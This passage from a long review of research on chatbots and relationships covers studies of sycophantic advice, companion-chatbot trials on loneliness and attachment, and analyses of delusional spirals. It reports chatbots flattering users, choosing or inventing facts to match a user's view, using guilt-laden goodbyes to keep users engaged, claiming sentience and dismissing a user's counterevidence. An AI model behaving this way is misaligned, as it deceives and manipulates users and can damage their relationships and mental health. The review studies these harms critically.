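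Praise probably has some effect of its own. Participants in a separate study of single conversations said the sycophantic chatbot gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do than the neutral one did (d = 0.39). In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme than a chat about cats and dogs did. How much praise adds in a quarrel between partners is still unclear.

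A chatbot's lack of criticism can do harm even if its praise has no effect. Suppose Tom complains to a chatbot instead of a friend who would have asked whether Anna knew the date of his interview. If the chatbot never asks, he loses a chance to discover a misunderstanding. He loses much less if he would otherwise have brooded alone or called a friend who always agrees with him.

### Three weeks of agreement

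A chatbot might also affect a relationship by making other people seem less understanding, even if the user doesn't blame them for anything. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in five studies with 3,075 people, not counting those in the blame test.

In the first study, 228 people reported what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted much more emotional support and reassurance from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version felt they had received more emotional support (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73) than those who used the neutral one, but they did not find the chatbot more informative.

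The third study tested whether this affected how people thought about talking to someone close to them. After one conversation with a chatbot, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when people who imagined talking to a romantic partner were left out.

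The fourth study, the three-week trial, had 1,364 American participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group that used none of them. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of seven to twenty turns each. They chose from 16 topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

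By the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had used the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others. The table lists the main differences between the two groups.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower | 0.20 |
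| Preference for close people over the AI as a source of advice | Weaker | 0.19 |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No clear difference | 0.11 |

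The drop in satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers preregistered it and corrected for multiple comparisons. Among the primary outcomes, only participants' preference between advice from the AI and advice from people close to them clearly changed.

The researchers suggest that other people seemed less understanding when compared with the sycophantic AI. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers did not directly control the size of the gap, so people who were already less satisfied with their social lives may have come to feel more understood by the AI.

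Ibrahim and colleagues ran the blame test to check another explanation, that people thought less of those they had argued with after these conversations. The result counts against this explanation, at least after one conversation, but it is weaker evidence against a gradual effect over twelve.

The effects on advice-seeking did not depend on how strong people's social ties were, how agreeable they were or how much they already trusted AI advice. This does not support the idea that only lonely or trusting people respond to sycophancy, although the trial could have missed a small group with extreme reactions.

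The trial measured satisfaction with social life in general, so we can't tell from it what happened to any particular marriage. Participants also changed topics, whereas Tom talks about Anna night after night. Someone who spends all twelve conversations on one person's faults might react more strongly, or might tire of the subject.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than those who chose either alternative to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to steer most of them away from flattery.

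### How the wording of a question affects the answer

A chatbot's answer may also depend on whether Tom asks if he is overreacting to the forgotten interview or says that he is right to be angry.

Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of difference in *Sweet Talkers*. They collected 300 relationship problems from social media and wrote each one in eight ways. Four versions expressed doubt, such as "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way," from someone who felt jealous despite a partner's constant reassurance. The other four assumed that the user was right, as in "I think these feelings are valid." Each set of four consisted of a statement, a conditional sentence, a question and a command.

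GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 2,400 versions and then a follow-up question, such as "Are you sure?" The researchers scored each reply for signs of sycophancy, including whether it accepted the user's view of the situation without questioning it.

Grammar alone made no systematic difference. The user's stance mattered more, but when averaged across grammatical forms, it made a difference only for GPT-5 Mini. That model's first reply accepted the user's framing in about 68% of the doubtful versions and 70% of the confident ones. After the follow-up, the figures were 67% and 95%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the averages for doubtful and confident versions were almost the same both before and after the follow-up.

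The follow-up question also reduced excessive reassurance from GPT-5 Mini, from about 55% of its first replies to 39% of its second ones. But GPT-5 Mini also challenged the user less often, in 17% of replies instead of 22%. Gemini 3 Flash challenged the user in about 34% both times. A user who asks "Are you sure?" might therefore mistake a less reassuring tone for a second opinion, even though the chatbot still hasn't questioned the original account.

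The evidence for this effect of stance is weak because it depends on who scores the replies. These figures come from human scorers. When a language model scored GPT-5 Mini's second replies, the pattern reversed, with the chatbot accepting the framing less often in the confident versions (58%) than in the doubtful ones (68%). The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens, about 75 words, which leaves little room to explore another explanation.

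None of the eight versions included the partner's account. Tom may avoid revealing the answer he wants by wording his complaint neutrally, but the chatbot will still lack any facts about Anna that he leaves out. Asking it what information it would need from Anna might be more useful than rephrasing the complaint, though the study did not test this.

### Do people act on the advice?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people act on an AI's advice in a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants in the advice group talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later reported following its advice.

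Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says that the researchers asked participants two weeks after the conversation whether they had followed the advice. Participants were less likely to report following it when the personal problem was severe or the recommendation was high-stakes, but about 60% still did.

These figures suggest that personal advice from a chatbot often affects what people do, but they probably overstate its influence. They are self-reported, and some participants may have already planned to do what the chatbot advised. Following advice to talk to a partner over dinner is also very different from following advice to leave. The 75% figure also covers advice on health and careers, not just relationships.

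*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. The advice may still have been useful, since a sensible decision can leave someone's general well-being unchanged.

People also pay some attention to the reasons a chatbot gives. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This protects people only to a limited extent in a dispute with a spouse, because a chatbot can justify its advice coherently from an incomplete story. If Tom leaves out that he never told Anna the date of his interview, the advice to confront her may seem reasonable.

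In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral or challenging one. The researchers also found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

### A chatbot designed to help with a conflict

A chatbot can also encourage people to deal with conflict constructively. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot instructed to act as an empathetic relationship therapist. The researchers randomly assigned 258 people with a conflict in their romantic relationship to talk to Amanda or do a short writing task.

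The 130 people in the Amanda group discussed their conflict in a single session of at least 20 exchanges. The other 128 wrote about theirs from the perspective of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone involved. According to Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*, both groups reported improvements in the problem, their relationship and their own well-being, both immediately afterwards and two weeks later, with no significant difference between the groups. Vowels and colleagues found improvements on 13 of their 14 measures.

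The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from quarrels fading on their own. The final analysis also left out the 18 people who did not return, some of whom may have found the session unhelpful.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two methods are equally effective. With about 120 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.36. The result does suggest that the chatbot was not dramatically better than an exercise that needs only pen and paper. The researchers excluded anyone who mentioned abuse or thoughts of self-harm, so the results don't show that Amanda would be safe for people in those situations.

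Amanda and the chatbots in the experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and Luettgau all ran on versions of GPT-4o. The experiments differ too much to compare their results directly, but talking to an AI about a partner can influence people in more than one way, because a chatbot can be instructed to approve of whatever the user did or to act like a therapist.

### The missing evidence from the other spouse

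No published experiment appears to have followed people through months of one-sided conversations about their spouse and also collected the spouse's account. The closest trial lasted three weeks, covered a range of personal topics, and collected information about relationships only from the chatbot users. The relationship chatbot trial focused on partners, but it had one session and relied on participants' own ratings.

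The other spouse's account matters partly because it would show whether anything had changed at home. Tom might say that he feels the same about Anna while she notices that he no longer asks about her day. Or he might report more anger after each chat but treat her as kindly as before. Researchers could ask both of them about the same evenings, without letting either see the other's answers.

Anna's account would also help show whether Tom's growing distrust was a response to real lies or to a misunderstanding. It would not settle every disagreement, but researchers who hear only from Tom cannot tell which was the case.

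A strong experiment would compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and with no chatbot, then follow both spouses after the conversations ended. But giving couples a chatbot that might damage their marriage would be hard to justify. A safer design could recruit people who already discuss their partners with a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that asks for the partner's side. If their relationships went better than the others', this would show that changing the chatbot can help, but not how much harm the original had done. Reports of divorces can't show that either, because nobody knows how those marriages would have gone without the chatbot.

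## Do companion chatbots change how users feel and relate to other people?

A chatbot could affect Tom's marriage even if he never mentioned Anna to it. If he came to prefer its company to hers, they might drift apart. This worry is usually about companion chatbots, such as Replika or the invented characters on the platform Character.AI, though people also use general assistants for company.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Of those who had used AI in these ways, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 5% had used one designed for companionship.

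Younger people seem to use AI companions more. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on Britons aged 18 to 24, found that four in five had interacted with one and that roughly half of those did so regularly. Only one in four said they trusted companions "completely" or "quite a bit". *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which about three quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The surveys may count different things as companionship, so age is probably not the only reason for the gap between a third and four fifths. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has also collected its research on the subject in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

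### How attachment forms

Strangers often become close by gradually telling each other more personal things. Psychologists have turned this into an exercise called the Fast Friends procedure, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used a 15-minute text version with 492 students in Germany.

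Participants read replies that real students or PaLM 2, an older Google language model, had written in advance, though they thought they were chatting live. The model had generated six student characters and answered the questions as each of them. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more in each successive picture.

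After personal questions, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the partner when an AI had written the replies (4.48 out of 9) than when students had (3.85). After small talk, there was no clear difference. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a stranger might respond coldly or misuse what they say, whereas an AI doesn't face those risks.

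Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered their average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and led them to write about 8% less. The label had this effect whether a human or the AI had written the replies, so the effect reflects people's attitude to AI rather than the quality of its writing. Participants who knew they were reading an AI's replies still felt about one point closer to the AI at the end than at the start.

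The AI's advantage over humans is less certain than the effect of the label. Each participant met one of only three human partners or three AI characters of their own gender, so a couple of reserved students could have lowered the human average. Kleinert and colleagues found no clear differences between individual partners, but more partners would have made the result more convincing. The replies were also prepared beforehand, so participants came to feel closer to a partner who never responded to anything they said.

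Companion chatbots respond to users, and many remember earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by randomly giving some participants a chatbot that could access their previous chats. Participants rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without it, but memory had little effect on most outcomes, including attachment. A warm manner had more effect. It increased people's sense that the chatbot understood them by 10 points and made even chatbots without memory seem more personal.

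Constant availability is harder to test, because a trial that schedules five or ten minutes a day removes most of it. When Tom most wants to talk, at two in the morning, a friend might be asleep, but the chatbot would still answer.

### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Several randomised trials have followed people for weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) had new university students text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another new student, or write a one-sentence diary entry each day. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of one model that ranged from warm to cold. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional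 Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers that varied whether people used ChatGPT by text or by voice, and what they talked about.

| Comparison | People recruited | Length | Loneliness and social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 183 | 21 days | No clear difference |
| Chatbot, fellow student or diary | 296 | 14 days | Loneliness fell only with a fellow student |
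| Warm or cold chatbot | 2,028 | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
| ChatGPT by text or voice, on various topics | 2,539 | 28 days | Loneliness fell overall, but so did socialising |

The last result is the hardest to interpret because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may not have caused the changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people finished, and those who found the conversations unpleasant may have been more likely to drop out.

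The word-game trial had a group without a chatbot, but the trial ended with only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about d = 0.45. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive. That was a sensible precaution, but sharing such things is much of what makes people feel close to a companion.

After one and two weeks, people in the Replika group did express a stronger wish for company and support than those playing word games such as Wordle, but the difference had gone by the third week. Talking to a chatbot may have made them want more conversation, or left them wanting something it could not provide. The participants had not been looking for a companion, and four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting with it, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing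 the games.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day and told 60 others to use AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and reported liking other people's company more over time.

Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting Sam, the chatbot. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages on average with either partner, according to Gizmodo. Loneliness fell by around 9% in the group that texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the diary did, although UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), notes that Sam expressed more empathy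 than the human partners. Students were also in a better mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary.

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the difference may come from giving support as well as receiving it. Students were more likely to return a partner's care when that partner was human, which may have made them feel that they mattered. A simpler possibility is that students felt less alone because another new student might become a friend. The trial can't separate these explanations. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, adds that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone who is isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

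### Liking it less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues looked more closely at attachment in their trial. They identified a pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with friendly, self-revealing replies, and added or subtracted it in fixed amounts to control how warm the chatbot was. This produced five versions, ranging from one that claimed to have feelings and experiences to one that was cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

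In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. The warm versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month. This sadness grew over the four weeks in all the groups, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had used a warm version also felt more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

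Kirk and colleagues compare this with the way people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while liking for the chatbot fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. The 23% is not alarming in itself, because sadness increased in about 68% of all participants and liking fell in about 41%, so the two would have coincided in about 28% of people even if they were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions of the chatbot than with cold ones, and the gap grew to about 9 points when the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters.

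Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a chatbot claims a life story. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was between the neutral version and the moderately warm one.

None of this had a measurable effect on people's mental health or social lives. The warm and cold versions probably differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. People who talked about personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who talked about politics. This difference is tiny but surprising, since one might expect talking about problems to help.

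The warm versions did change a belief, though. After a month with one, people agreed more that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still did not believe it, but the chatbot's manner shifted their views on a question it had no instructions to argue about.

### Heavy use and lower well-being

By the end of the trial that Phang and colleagues describe, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence on it. The changes were clearest in the tenth of participants who used it most. Guingrich and Graziano note that these associations were small.

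The researchers in this randomised trial did not randomly assign the amount of use. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and people chose whether to do more. Those who were going to be lonely that month probably had more free time to spend on it. The same problem affects the finding that voice users did better than text users, because it depends on comparing people who spent equal amounts of time. If voice changed how long people used ChatGPT, adjusting for time undoes part of the random assignment.

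Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or told them more about themselves reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. In their subtitle, the researchers claim that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

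The word "predicts" overstates the evidence, because chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct link to well-being a year later. The links that appeared were between chatbot use, time with people and well-being, all measured at the second survey, and they were small. For each additional standard deviation of chatbot use, the path through less human contact corresponded to about 0.02 standard deviations of lower well-being.

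It is just as possible that seeing less of other people leads users to turn to chatbots for company. Zhang and colleagues accounted for how happy people were at the start, which helps, but measured time with other people only at the second survey. Their analysis of later chatbot use also didn't test whether earlier unhappiness had led to it. Testing both directions properly would take at least three surveys with the same full set of questions.

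Even then, without random assignment, a shared cause such as a failing marriage could explain why someone spends more evenings with a chatbot, sees fewer friends and is unhappier a year later. If the first survey took place before the marriage began to fail, its answers would not show the problem.

Dropout also skewed the sample, because people who had been happier or had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can only account for differences they knew about or were willing to make assumptions about.

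The trials and the survey don't contradict each other. A trial that pays people to chat for ten minutes a day shows how light use affects people who mostly didn't seek out a chatbot. It can't show what happens to someone who chooses to spend every evening chatting with one for a year. The survey, for its part, can't establish whether the chatbot is the cause.

### Replies that play on a goodbye

A companion app may earn more if its users stay longer, and an obvious time to try to keep them is when they say goodbye. If Tom types that he is off to dinner with Anna, the chatbot might reply that it will be lonely without him, which plays on guilt, or that it had been meaning to tell him something, which plays on the fear of missing out.

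*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how much people went on interacting after they had said goodbye. Manipulative replies increased this up to 14 times. That figure is for the most effective case, and it could reflect only a few extra messages, since most people presumably write little or nothing after a goodbye.

People sent those extra messages mainly out of curiosity or anger. Hints that they were missing something led them to ask what it was, while coercive or emotionally charged replies made some people uncomfortable and others resistant. Many people returned only briefly, often to correct the chatbot. Developers who measured only the number of messages would count all of these responses as success.

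A minute's delay before dinner would hardly harm a marriage, but the tactic could matter more for someone already attached to the chatbot. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. They rated their sadness at parting at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who just left. A reply designed to cause guilt would probably affect the first group more, and if Tom got one every evening, he could start putting off leaving.

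### Who gains, who loses, and users with partners

The most consistent benefit is a better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit doesn't seem to build up over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the improvement in mood from the warm versions shrank over the month. Sam improved students' mood but did not make them less lonely.

The evidence on who is at risk is less clear. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 more vulnerable people in their Replika group, who had poorer mental health, lower self-esteem or more loneliness, with the other 47. The vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships, but with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot early on became less dependent with an engaging voice than with text. The trials included few people in serious difficulty,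 so they provide little evidence about the tragedies that have led to lawsuits.

Many people who use companion chatbots have partners. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship when they joined, and single people were not clearly heavier users a year later. But Zhang and colleagues only adjusted for relationship status and didn't analyze people with partners separately. The main results of the four trials don't separate them either. Guingrich and Graziano asked how people felt about their relationship with their spouse or partner, but averaged the answer with 17 others on topics such as friendships, hobbies and a sense of belonging.

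The distinction matters because an hour with a chatbot can replace different things. If someone who lives alone would otherwise have watched television, no one loses any company. But if Tom spends that hour with a chatbot while Anna sits in the next room, she loses his company too. Zhang and colleagues make this point about partners, relatives and friends in general. Anna's loneliness score could rise even if Tom's did not change.

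## How can long conversations build up delusional beliefs?

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce an increasingly false belief. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. If Tom suspects Anna of plotting against him but drops the idea once she explains herself, he was only mistaken, whereas he may be deluded if he takes every explanation as further proof. Delusions can be part of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that may also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

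### How a suspicion can grow

The usual explanation for how long conversations build up delusional beliefs is a feedback loop. For example, Tom tells a chatbot that Anna has started taking phone calls in the garden, and wonders whether she is hiding something. The chatbot treats the worry as reasonable and suggests what the calls might mean. The next evening Tom returns with more details, because he is now watching for them, and the chatbot fits them into the story. Meanwhile, he stops listening to the people who might correct him. He no longer asks Anna about the calls because he doesn't trust her answers, and he avoids his sister because she argues with him.

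A chatbot can also argue directly against corrections from outside the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who was discussing AI sentience with a chatbot and brought it articles and accounts from acquaintances as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

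Each step can seem sensible to the person taking it. Suppose Tom first thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1:9) that Anna is plotting against him, and the chatbot then offers five points in support. By Bayes' rule, Tom should multiply his odds, for each point, by how many times more likely that point would be if the plot were real than if it weren't. If he treats each point as twice as likely if the plot is real, his odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, making him 78% sure.

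But the chatbot looked only for points on one side, and it could probably find five odd details in any marriage. If Tom allows for this and multiplies his odds by only 1.2 for each point, he ends up at about 22%. If all five points are just rewordings of the phone calls that made him suspicious, he should multiply by 1 and stay at 10%.

A partial discount may not protect him for long. If he multiplies by 1.2 for each of five points an evening, he still passes 78% on the fourth evening.

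### Could a perfectly rational user spiral?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who always follows Bayes' rule. She has to decide between two statements, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% chance. In the simulation, the first is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

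1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
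4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reported fact raises or lowers the user's odds for the falsehood by a factor of 1.5. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes at least 12 more facts for it than against it. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic replies.

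Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (the assumptions imply a rate below 1%). Half the users spiralled when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Its replies depended only on the user's opinions, so each user became certain of whichever opinion happened to get ahead early. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were clearly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, because its errors did not depend on what the user had just said.

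Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a sycophantic chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to present. When she voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot responds with a supporting fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic one does so 64% of the time, because it chooses between two facts and only one has to support her opinion.

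In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning the user also helped. The simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. She spiralled into delusion much less often, and did best against extreme flattery, which is easy to detect. But sycophancy still raised her risk when it affected between 10% and 50% of replies. A chatbot that selectively presented true facts was harder for her to detect than one that made up false ones.

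However, her remaining risk was low. If she starts at 50% and correctly understands what the chatbot might be doing, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny risk matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

Real people may do worse than this user. The paper cites press reports on Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them but continued to spiral.

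The simulation shows that sycophancy could produce false certainty without any illness or bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that this has happened to real users. The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, whereas Tom can still ask Anna. The simulated user would also change her mind if given enough contrary facts, unlike someone with a clinical delusion.

### What the chat logs contain

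Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had very bad experiences with chatbots. The logs came from volunteers who reported psychological harm, a support group called the Human Line Project, and people whom journalists had referred. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. When the model was known, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and some from GPT-5, so newer models may behave differently.

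The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label every message. They checked a sample of 20 messages for each kind by hand. The table shows how common some kinds were and how often the human raters agreed with Gemini's flags.

| Kind of message | Share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
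|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is therefore fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance may be much too high. The same problem affects the paper's main finding, that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper). That total also includes restatements of what the user said, which are often harmless.

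All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to return it and to claim sentience within its next few messages. Nine logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and three involved a feeling of being watched. None of the published summaries centres on suspicion of a spouse, so these cases are only indirect evidence about someone like Tom.

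Conversations went on more than twice as long when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed sentience, claimed abilities it lacked or told users that their ideas were hugely important. The analysis adjusted for how far through a conversation each message came, so it mainly shows that these messages are more common in long conversations, not that they kept people talking. People who are already absorbed may both chat for longer and fall in love.

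The study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots often affirm ordinary users too, so we can't tell from the logs which behaviours distinguish delusional spirals from other conversations. Moore was cautious in an interview for Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" such spirals.

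### Who leads whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to test whether a chatbot's replies affect what users write next or only echo delusions they already had. Its statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether a message will endorse a delusion. In the model, each earlier delusional message raises that probability by an amount that fades as the conversation continues, and the effects of messages that come close together add up.

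The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. The table shows how many messages it took for each kind of influence to lose half its strength, counting only messages from the side being influenced. It also shows the average factor by which each kind of influence multiplied the odds of a delusional message, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Half-life (messages) | Average effect on the odds |
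|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages on the chatbot | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| User's messages on the user | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. The delusion persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier replies. In Tom's case, once the chatbot had called the garden calls suspicious, it would tend to keep treating them that way, even on an evening when Tom was less sure.

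These results show which messages predict later ones, but they don't prove influence. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides may produce delusional messages for a while because of the topic. The labelling could also have exaggerated the pattern. The model labelled each message with the previous three as context, so one delusional message may have made the next look delusional too. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

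### Thinking with a chatbot

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives a philosophical account of why a chatbot might sustain a delusion better than a diary would. It builds on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they rely on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. Osler imagines that Otto relies instead on a chatbot, which lists a non-existent museum among his favourite places and might show him a generated picture of himself there. On this view, the error is part of Otto's own remembering, and he is hallucinating with the AI.

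The user can also supply the false belief. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. In 2021 he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen. Osler argues that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something that feels like another person, so its agreement can make a private fantasy seem like a shared reality.

Osler's theory, which Osler did not test, involves three features of chatbots. Memory lets a chatbot tailor its replies to earlier conversations, warmth makes its support feel personal, and constant agreement removes the resistance a friend might offer. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on attachment, while warm chatbots made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. That belief is a common theme in the logs, but the trial did not measure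 delusions.

The theory also leaves open how much difference the chatbot made. Doctors judged that Chail was suffering from psychosis, and even if his delusion was spread across him and the chatbot, that does not show what he would have done without the chatbot.

### Cause, trigger or new content?

"AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) calls it a working construct rather than a validated clinical entity. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom.

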